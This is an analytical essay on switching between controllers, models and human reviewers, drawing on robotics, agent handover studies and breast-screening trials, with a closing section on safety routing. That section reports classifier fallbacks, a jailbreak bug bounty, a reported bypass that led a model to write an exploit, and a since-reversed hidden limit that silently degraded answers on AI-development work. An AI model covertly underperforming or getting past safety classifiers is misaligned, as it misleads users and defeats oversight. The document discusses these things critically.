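Controller P doubles the distance from the goal in its first step and reduces it to zero in its second. Alternating between controllers interrupts each one after it has increased the distance and before it can correct this. An agent that has deleted part of a program but not yet written the replacement is at a similar point.

### How engineers make switching safe

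One remedy is to limit how often the system may switch. In the example, running each controller for two steps at a time is enough. More generally, suppose that after a controller runs for n steps, the error is at most c × rⁿ times its starting value, where c allows for an initial increase and r is the factor by which the error then shrinks each step. With c = 2 and r = 0.9, the error after seven steps is at most 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96 times its starting value. If every controller meets this bound and runs for at least seven steps at a time, the error shrinks from each switch to the next.

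Another remedy is to check that each controller finishes where the next one can safely start. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, used this method for a robot that batted a ping-pong ball over an obstacle and brought it to rest on its paddle. No single controller could do the whole job. Each had a *domain*, the set of ball positions and velocities from which it would bring the ball to its own goal. One controller *prepares* another if

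goal of the first ⊂ domain of the second

Burridge and colleagues worked backwards from the final goal, adding controllers that each brought the ball into the domain of one already in the chain. At any moment, the robot used the controller nearest the end of the chain whose domain contained the ball. In theory, this brings the ball to the final goal from anywhere in any domain. The rule also showed where the chain needed another controller. A juggled ball bounces too high for the controller that holds it still, so they added a catching controller between the juggling and holding controllers.

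The robot succeeded in 49 of 60 trials. Burridge and colleagues then made the catching domain stricter and added backup controllers with larger but unproven domains, and the robot succeeded in 57 of 60. The proof assumes exact domains and a correct reading of the ball's state, and the real robot had neither. In the first set of trials, wrong readings made the robot switch back to an earlier controller 98 times, and it reversed each switch before it next hit the ball. Burridge and colleagues also warn that errors in the model of the machine could make the system cycle among its controllers.

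The *Simplex architecture* instead keeps a simple, verified controller ready to take over from a complex one. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University designed it so that control software could be changed safely while a system is running, according to *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998). *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow, verified one. A checker checks whether the fast program's list is in order, and the slow program runs if the list is wrong or late.

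A machine often cannot check in this way whether a steering command is correct, so Simplex checks whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which the backup could still recover. If a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second and its backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the system checks ten times a second and the car holds its speed between checks, the backup has to take over while the wall is at least 42 metres away. Until then, the main controller may do anything that keeps the car within this limit. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2013) note that the main controller may use any design, so it could be a neural network that nobody can verify.

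In aviation, this approach is known as runtime assurance. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the older control laws of the Boeing 747. Sha states that the main controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the second can handle. The guarantee depends on knowing how the machine behaves. If a wet road halves the car's braking, the stopping distance becomes 80 metres, and a takeover at 42 metres is too late. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha likewise note in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change a machine so much that the original backup no longer works.

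### What language models lack

These methods rely on a known state and a proven region of recovery, and neither has a counterpart for language models. A few numbers describe the ball's position and velocity, but an agent's state includes the conversation so far, the files, any running programs and whatever it has changed in the outside world. There is no agreed measure of how far that state is from the goal. Even finding the mistakes is hard. In their paper on workloads, routers and pools, Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark on which leading models identified the step that caused a hallucination only 41.1% of the time.

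Models sometimes recover. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes a staged conversation in which Llama 3.1 8B had to obey fixed rules, including a word limit, while later instructions conflicted with them. It broke the word limit in the second and third turns, and a reminder in the fourth got it to comply again. But one recovery does not define a set of situations from which the model will always recover, and Simplex needs such a set to decide when the backup must take over.

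Simplex also requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the backup, but a language model that takes over usually reads everything the previous model wrote, including its mistakes. A router can easily limit how often it switches, but without known values of c and r, a designer cannot work out how long each model should run.

### How soon a switch changes what happens

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how much changing models partway through a task alters the rest of it. Two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, tried to fix real software bugs. Gonuguntla went back to a point 30% or 70% through each run, restored the files to their state at that point, and let either the same model or the other one continue from the same history. The runs continued by the same model showed how much the rest of the task varies without a change of model.

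After an early switch, the next action differed from the original one in 74% of cases when the larger model took over and in 77% when the smaller one did. When the original model continued instead, the next action differed in 35% of cases for the smaller model and 6% for the larger.

This matters when testing a router on stored runs, because the tester either looks up what the second model did in its own recorded run or assumes the rest of the first model's run would have stayed the same. The table gives the share of recorded steps that came before the first difference and so still described a situation that really occurred.

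| Original model and switch point | Same model continued | Other model took over |
|---|---|---|
| Small, early | 27% | 3% |
| Small, late | 63% | 34% |
| Large, early | 74% | 8% |
| Large, late | 86% | 39% |

In five cases, involving three bugs, changing models also changed whether the bug was fixed, while none of the 359 same-model runs had a different outcome from the original. Gonuguntla's predictions of the results of switching, based on stored runs, missed all three successes that occurred and included two that did not occur.

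These models fixed only 0–3% of the bugs, so there were very few successes to compare. Both were small, compressed models, and stronger ones might diverge less. The comparison also counted two commands as different whenever their text differed, even if they had the same effect. The experiment is good evidence that stored runs are a poor substitute for live ones, but it does not show whether switching usually helps or harms.

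### What the receiving model inherits

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that question in *The Handoff Tax*, from 58,000 runs on 500 software bugs. They paired a weak model with a strong one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows averages over seven switch points, for tasks that the weak model was still working on at the switch. Costs are per task.

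| | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Weak, then strong with full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Weak, then strong with edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Weak, then strong from the beginning | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

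With the full history, the strong model closed only 47% of the quality gap for Claude and 36% for GPT. For Claude, discarding the weak model's work and starting again was cheaper and more successful. The last row combines separate runs of the two models, which is reasonable because a fresh start keeps nothing from the first attempt.

Removing the weak model's history but keeping its edited files raised the strong model's success rate by 3.1 percentage points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The history therefore seems to mislead the strong model. In a further test with Claude, warning the strong model that a different model had done the earlier work raised the success rate only from 69.3% to 70.5%. Even without the history, the strong model did worse than when it started fresh, probably because some of the inherited edits were bad.

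Restarting the task comes closest to a known state, because the strong model begins where its tests began. Its measured success rate still applies, as long as the designer accounts for the remaining tasks being harder, since the easier ones have already been finished. But restarting is possible only when the system can undo everything the first model did. For example, it can easily restore a folder of files but can't take back an email that was sent.

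When the strong model went first, the history helped rather than hurt. The weak Claude model solved 65.6% of tasks with the full history and 60.9% with only the files. The weak GPT model solved 81.0% and 75.4%. Working alone, the weak models solved 54.6% (Claude) and 63.6% (GPT) of the same tasks, so they benefited from both the strong model's edits and its history.

History can also help when the two models are more evenly matched. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points during software repairs and had Qwen, Gemma or Devstral models of similar size take over. With the previous model's log or notes, the new model needed 20–59% fewer steps than with the files alone. The share of tasks solved rose less consistently, by 1 to 15 percentage points. In a third of the cases, the bug was already fixed and the new model only had to avoid undoing the fix. Where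 work remained, models with only the files finished 14–24% of the tasks, compared with 24–28% for models with the most useful form of history.

The instructions in that experiment presented the log and notes as evidence to check against the files. Some of the notes had fixed headings for the files changed, the tests run, the remaining doubts and the risk of undoing a change. Such notes are much shorter than a full log. But models wrote these notes, so a note may repeat a false belief that the next model could have detected from the log.

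The best direction also depends on when important information arrives. In conversations where users revealed their requirements bit by bit, Ganz and colleagues found that switching from the weak Claude model to the strong one recovered 86% of the gap in quality, compared with 31% for the opposite order. The last requirement came after the switch, so only the second model received all the requirements.

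Switching models can affect performance even if the new model writes only one reply. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested every ordered pair among nine models, with one model handling the early turns and the other handling the last. On a test of following several instructions at once, the last model's success rate ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 13 points higher than when it handled the whole conversation itself. The difference was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 pairs, compared with about four expected by chance.

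The effect also depended on the order. GPT-5-nano did 13 points better after Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled the early turns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly 8 points worse after GPT-5-nano. In a second test, the models answered questions about a passage that stayed in view throughout. Some still did worse after a switch, which Khraishi and colleagues attribute to the new model treating earlier answers as settled instead of rereading the passage. A company that replaces a model in the middle of a conversation should therefore test that pair in that order.

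### Choosing when to hand over

*TACIT-Switch* (2026) compares four ways to time the choice between a cheap and a strong model. The system can decide before the task starts, decide once after a trial period whether to continue or restart, get the strong model's help with single steps, or monitor the work and hand over permanently when needed. A permanent handover allows at most one switch, so the system cannot cycle as the two controllers did, though it can still switch at a bad moment.

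In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find a good moment for a strong model to hand over to a cheaper one. They first looked at tasks on which the cheaper model failed after an early handover but succeeded after a later one. By the later point, the strong model had usually produced a substantial piece of work, tested or inspected it, and narrowed down what was left to do. The work did not need to have passed a test. In one case, the strong model had only traced a fault to one part of a file compressor, and the cheaper model then rewrote that part correctly.

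These three signs resemble the *prepares* condition, because they describe a state from which the next model should be able to finish. But the detector learned them from another AI system's judgement of where each of 4,000 runs was ready for a handover. The training labels did not record whether a cheaper model succeeded from that point, so the detector does not estimate any particular model's competence region.

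Handing a task from a strong model to a weaker one partway through worked well for some pairs. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, Kimi K3 alone solved 73.5% for $4.73 per task, and Qwen 3.8 27B alone solved 29.2%. Starting with Kimi and handing over once to Qwen solved 72.6% for $1.28 per task, although this counts Qwen as free because it can run on the user's own machine. A router that could change models at every turn solved 66.4% for $4.37. Handing over from GPT-5.6 Sol to Qwen lowered the success rate from 68.1% to 60.2%. Of 22 combinations of models and benchmarks, 10 lost at least 5% of the strong model's success rate.

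Asking the strong model to decide when to hand over was unreliable. When Li and colleagues gave the three signs to the models as instructions, Kimi never handed over, GLM-5.3 handed over on 6 of the 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol on all of them. The researchers suspect that frequent switching lets errors build up, which would explain the turn-by-turn router's poor result, but they did not test this separately.

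A designer can certify a system that changes models mid-task by treating each complete task as one input, although none of these systems can prove that a handover is safe. The designer freezes the models, the detector and the form in which the history passes between them, runs the whole system on fresh tasks, and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the number of failures. The Kimi and Qwen pair failed on 31 of 113 tasks, which would give an upper limit of about 35% on its failure rate at 95% confidence. This figure is only an illustration, because Li and colleagues chose how to pass on the history partly from results on the same tasks. A real certificate would need new tasks, and the designer would have to test again after replacing either model or changing what the second one receives.

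## Passing cases to people

When a router passes a case to a person, that person joins the pool, and the designer has to measure their competence region too. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because the person may be less accurate on the cases the router passes to them. Suppose a model can handle 9,200 of every 10,000 cases and defers the other 800, and a reviewer is right on 99% of the first group and 90% of the second. The reviewer's error rate is 1.7% across all 10,000 cases but 10% on the 800 they would actually review.

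The best evidence on these systems comes from medical screening, because hospitals record each doctor's decisions and later learn which patients were ill.

### Learning from past decisions when to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; later published in *Nature Medicine*) describes CoDoC, a system that trains a rule for when to defer to a clinician and leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged. Training the rule requires the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each past case.

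At each score, CoDoC compares how deferring would change *sensitivity*, the share of ill people the system detects, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose 5% of all healthy women and 4% of all women with cancer score just above the AI's cut-off for disease. The AI would call all of them back for more tests. Clinicians would clear 80% of these healthy women but would also wrongly clear 30% of those with cancer. Deferring these cases therefore raises specificity by 4 percentage points and lowers sensitivity by 1.2. The system should defer if the designer gives both equal weight, but if sensitivity counts four times as much, the AI should decide, because the loss then counts as 4.8 points.

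Because cancer is rare, the counts at any one score are noisy, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. Smoothing gave nearly the same results as searching directly for the best cut-offs when there were plenty of past cases, and better results when there were few.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the rule on records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle the result.

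| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to those readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

By these figures, CoDoC produced about a fifth fewer false alarms than the two readers, although the abstract reports a 25% reduction. When it deferred to a single reader, it improved on the sensitivity or specificity of every reader not included in its training data.

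A second test used chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, with five commercial AI systems. All five were more accurate than the radiologists, yet deferring some cases to the radiologists raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 points at similar sensitivity. A person who is less accurate on average can therefore still improve the pool's results. The two strongest systems gained nothing. Dvijotham and colleagues then tried a rule that could use up to ten separate ranges of scores and was trained on the test answers themselves, but it barely improved on the AI alone. For those two systems, the AI's confidence did not predict which cases the radiologists would read better, so no rule based on it could have helped much.

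These results come from simulations that used decisions doctors had already made while reading every case in their normal work. No doctor worked with CoDoC itself. A live test can reveal problems that a simulation misses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past examinations from Britain's National Health Service. In simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the inputs had shifted enough that they had to reset its threshold.

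### What trials have found

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or higher.

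*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
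| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings. Its interval cancer rate was 0.88 times that of the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to, but did not establish a decrease. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference of 11, while screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group. Most of those extra cancers would therefore probably not have been discovered within two years otherwise. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade growths confined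 to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless.

MASAI is good evidence that a router can safely decide how many people read a case. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that a router can safely decide whether anyone reads a case at all. The trial also tested the routing together with the AI's marks on the images, so the gain in detection may come more from the marks than from the routing.

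In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, the AI declared low-risk mammograms normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports the results, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Compared with standard double reading, this approach cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. However, the share of women called back rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which means seven more women were called back for each additional cancer found. The study was prospective, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation, but a detection rate leaves out cancers that screening missed. Researchers would need to follow the women whose cases the AI cleared for interval cancers, as MASAI did, to establish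 that clearing them was safe.

Norwegian records suggest what such a system would miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* scored past mammograms from 1 to 10, including 949 cancers found at screening and 305 interval cancers. If the AI had cleared all mammograms scored 1 to 7, the range that MASAI classed as low risk, without a radiologist, it would have missed 26 (2.7%) of the cancers that radiologists found at screening. The same range contained 109 of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found either. The extra cancers that AI support helps to find among higher scores could outnumber those 26, but the women helped would be different from those harmed.

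The next large trial, England's EDITH, is planned to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will not settle whether the AI can clear cases alone, because at least one radiologist will still read every image, as Zhang Jiawei (2026) reports in Xinhua's *UK launches large-scale AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*.

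### How people change when they see only deferred cases

A reviewer's past accuracy was measured on a different mix of cases from the one an AI passes on. If 10,000 mammograms include 60 detectable cancers, and an AI clears 7,000 of them containing 2 cancers, the remaining 3,000 include 58, so the cancer rate in the images people read rises from 0.6% to 1.9%. By contrast, if a filter automatically removes obviously harmful posts and passes on the doubtful ones, moderators may see fewer harmful posts than before.

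How often harmful cases appear affects how well people detect them. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. So reviewers could become more alert if a router raises the share of harmful cases they see, and could miss more if it lowers that share. Greater alertness may also bring more false alarms, which might partly explain the rise in women called back in the Spanish study, although the AI's support for the readers could also have caused it.

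Hernström and colleagues used this effect deliberately in the MASAI trial. They showed radiologists each risk score because they expected this to reduce false alarms among low-risk images and missed cancers among high-risk ones. The trial supports the whole procedure but did not separately test the effect of showing the scores.

The mix of cases also matters when testing aids for reviewers. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?*, describes a system that tells radiologists how reliable the AI is on a given mammogram. It was associated with a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of the women it cleared had no cancer. In ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, clearing everyone would put that second figure above 99%. The test cases must therefore have included a far higher proportion of cancers than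 usual, and radiologists might behave differently in daily practice.

Reviewers' skills may also fade, since they get less practice on the kinds of cases the model handles. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel for growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. The AI also assisted doctors during examinations instead of taking cases away from them. Deferral could have a larger effect, because reviewers get no practice on the cases the model takes, or a smaller one,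 because they still decide their remaining cases unaided.

Telling people that an AI was unsure can also affect their judgement, sometimes for the better. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi and colleagues (2022) had people classify wildlife photographs that an AI had deferred. People did significantly better when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. One possible explanation is that a warning makes people look harder, while seeing an uncertain prediction can lead them to repeat the AI's mistake. Designers should therefore be careful about passing on the model's answer along with the case.

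MASAI's radiologists used their own judgment alongside the AI's output. They were told to call back every woman in the highest-risk group, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of that group. They also read each image before switching on the AI's marks, so they could form their own view first.

### Teaching people where a model is weak

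In many systems, a person sees every case with the model's answer and decides whether to rely on it. The person then acts as the router and has to know where the model is reliable. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people this. Their algorithm searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. People then practised on examples from each group and received feedback.

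This training raised accuracy by about 5% on the task of finding traffic lights in blurred road images. It had little effect on multiple-choice questions, possibly because people could already judge the AI's answers from its explanations. Without the training, advice on when to trust the AI made people slower and less accurate. A list of a model's weak points is therefore unlikely to help much by itself. People seem to need practice at recognising these cases, and a designer has to check that the practice works for the specific task.

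Testing reviewers on deferred cases, under working conditions, avoids relying on accuracy measured on a different mix of cases. But certifying each reviewer takes many cases. For a 10% error limit, a reviewer must complete 29 cases without an error, the same number required for a region, and a reviewer with a true error rate of 5% would pass only 23% of the time.

### When too many cases need review

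Passing cases to people helps only if they have time to review them. Suppose a model accepts 9,200 of 10,000 daily cases and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 92 errors. It defers the other 800, but staff can review only 500. If the system uses the model's answers for the remaining 300, and 40% of those are wrong, they add 120 errors, more than the accepted cases produced.

The 120 errors also undermine any guarantee on the accepted answers. The model now answers 9,500 cases with 212 errors (2.2%), so a certificate for a 1.5% limit would no longer hold, even though neither the model nor its inputs have changed.

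The table compares the alternatives, assuming that reviewers get 10% of deferred cases wrong. The second row also assumes that the model's error rate is 20% on 300 of the deferred cases and 52% on the other 500, which averages 40%.

| What happens to the 300 | Wrong answers that day | Cases without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers, cases chosen at random | 92 + 50 + 120 = 262 | 0 |
| Model answers the 300 it handles best | 92 + 50 + 60 = 202 | 0 |
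| Cases wait in a queue | 92 + 50 = 142 | 300, until later |
| System refuses to answer | 92 + 50 = 142 | 300 |
| Enough staff to review all 800 | 92 + 80 = 172 | 0 |

A queue works only if the overload is temporary. If 800 cases arrive every day and staff can review 500, the backlog reaches 3,000 after ten days, which is six days' work. A single day like that leaves 300 cases waiting, and if arrivals then drop to 450 a day, staff need six days to clear them. Putting urgent cases first reduces the harm. ICT&health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026) describes a Californian system that gives faster follow-up to women whose mammograms suggest the highest risk. Without more staff, though, moving some patients forward makes others wait longer.

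If reviewers can handle 500 cases a day, the system should defer the 500 for which review helps most. As with passing inputs between models, these are the cases with the largest difference between the model's error rate and the reviewer's, which may not be the ones on which the model is least confident. CoDoC can include a penalty for each deferral, which the designer can raise until the expected number of deferrals matches the staff available. But this only limits the average, so on busy days the system can still defer more cases than the staff can review. If the system instead picks the top 500 each day, whether it defers a case depends on what else arrived, so a guarantee for a fixed threshold does not apply. The designer has to test the whole policy on full days of cases, including the busiest.

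Flagging too many cases can use up the time that routing was meant to save. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction (2023)* analysed records from a chest X-ray system already in use and simulated sending clinicians the cases where they would probably disagree with the AI. It estimated that this would reduce their burden by only 4.8% and concluded that the approach needed fewer false predictions of disagreement.

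Refusal limits the number of wrong answers but also withholds correct ones. In the example, refusing 300 typical deferred cases withholds 180 correct answers. This may be acceptable for a chatbot whose users can look elsewhere, but a screening programme cannot leave a mammogram unread. For screening, it is usually safer to have a queue with a maximum waiting time and a rule for bringing in extra staff before cases exceed that limit.

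Managers may also ask staff to work faster. Reviewing all 800 cases in the time meant for 500 would beat letting the model answer the best 300 only if the reviewers' error rate stayed below about 14%. Designers can check this by separately measuring reviewers' accuracy on busy days.

Reviewers also need to see some cases the model would have accepted. Mixing in a random, unlabelled sample of these gives reviewers practice on routine work and can reveal the model's confident errors. In the example, 50 such cases a day would leave room for 450 deferred ones, so the designer has to account for the sample when setting the workload limit. AI support may eventually free up more time, as it did in MASAI, but the Royal College of Radiologists warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the EDITH trial will not remove Britain's immediate need for more radiologists.

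## Routing risky requests, and attempts to steer the router

When a competence region is based on safety instead of accuracy, a weak model can have a larger region than a strong one because it is less able to give dangerous help. AI companies therefore keep their strongest models away from some requests that those models would answer correctly, because a correct answer could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

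### Anthropic's fallbacks

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organisations, mainly for defending software against attack. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with added *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic argued that users would much prefer this to a refusal, and reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

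The cybersecurity check is a small cascade. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, a probe reads the model's hidden state on all traffic and sends whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The results from the probe and the language model together determine whether to block the request. Because the language model examines only what the probe sends it, it can't catch a dangerous request that the probe misses.

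The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that text the user did not type can therefore trigger a fallback. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and switching back may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation.

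The rules depend on the subject and the model. The table shows what happens to a flagged request, based on that page and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Type of request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with both good and harmful uses, such as virology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
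| Some work on developing frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | An Opus model may answer | No answer | No answer |

Anthropic allows Opus 5 to handle virology questions that are off limits to the more capable Opus 5.5, because it judges Opus 5 less able to carry out long research projects that could lead to serious harm. The newest version, Fable 5.2, keeps the same division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and that organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos.

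Anthropic has tested whether this routing limits what the public can do. The classifiers fired consistently on all its tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. This is good evidence that the routing limits people who ask openly for help with hacking. Evidence about people who try to evade the classifiers comes from an external bug bounty before Fable 5's launch, in which paid and volunteer attackers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal *jailbreak*, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

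### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifier lets through only requests that look clearly safe. It blocks some that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a *safety margin*. The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, since a user who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only those probably harmless requests.

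Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A narrow margin catches 9 of them and flags 100 harmless requests, while a wide one catches all 10 and flags 1,000 harmless requests. The wide margin prevents one more dangerous answer but causes 900 more needless fallbacks. As in Chow's rule, the choice depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. The wide margin is better if one dangerous answer is more than 900 times as bad as a needless fallback, which is easy to believe when the request is for help with a biological weapon.

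The margin grew after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, so it considered the bypass minor and thought it had reached only the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

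Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests falling back to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now usually reach Fable, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

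The 85% figure measures fallbacks, not classifier errors. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate before or after the change. The improvement could therefore come from both better accuracy and accepting slightly more risk.

### Hidden limits

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that made the model less effective, without telling the user, if it detected work on developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that the restriction avoided helping those most willing to break the company's terms.

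Anthropic reversed the policy within days of the launch, after a public outcry. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden one, the company said, can be narrower and cause few false alarms. Anthropic called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred no limits on such work. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its oversensitive visible filters, and called the hidden limits the damaging part.

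Anthropic is right about probing, because an attacker learns something from every visible block. But when a limit is hidden, a researcher who gets bad advice cannot tell whether the model is weak at the task or someone has weakened it, and so cannot find out by testing which tasks it does well. The 0.03% figure understates this problem, because the affected requests would have come mostly from the people doing that kind of work.

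In Anthropic's own apps, a notice now appears after each switch and a label shows which model answered. Users can turn switching off, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get no fallback unless they set one up. Anthropic sends them a refusal that identifies the classifier responsible, and marks any answer from the fallback.

### Restricting the user instead of the request

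OpenAI handles cybersecurity risks largely by controlling who may use its models. In February 2026, it began a pilot that gave people more access for defensive work if they established their identity and trustworthiness, and it used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Under the rules in *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. Requests then return an error. Vetted defenders can get approval for specific models and projects.

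Looking at activity over time can reveal an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking requests. However, a false alarm can do more damage than under Anthropic's system, where the user usually gets a worse answer. If a business has not given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation for seven days, unless an appeal succeeds sooner. If the business has provided identifiers, OpenAI can restrict one person after warnings and a human review.

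### Routing to a model that behaves better

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. The reasoning model is therefore supposed to be safer because it behaves better, rather than because it can do less, as with Anthropic's fallback.

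False alarms do less harm in this arrangement, since the user still gets an answer, which is slower but may be just as good. This matters because most alarms can be false when the messages being detected are very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would flag 99 of the 100 real cases and about 10,000 others, so around 99% of its alarms would be false. Refusing to answer all of those people would be hard to defend, but sending them to a more careful model might be reasonable.

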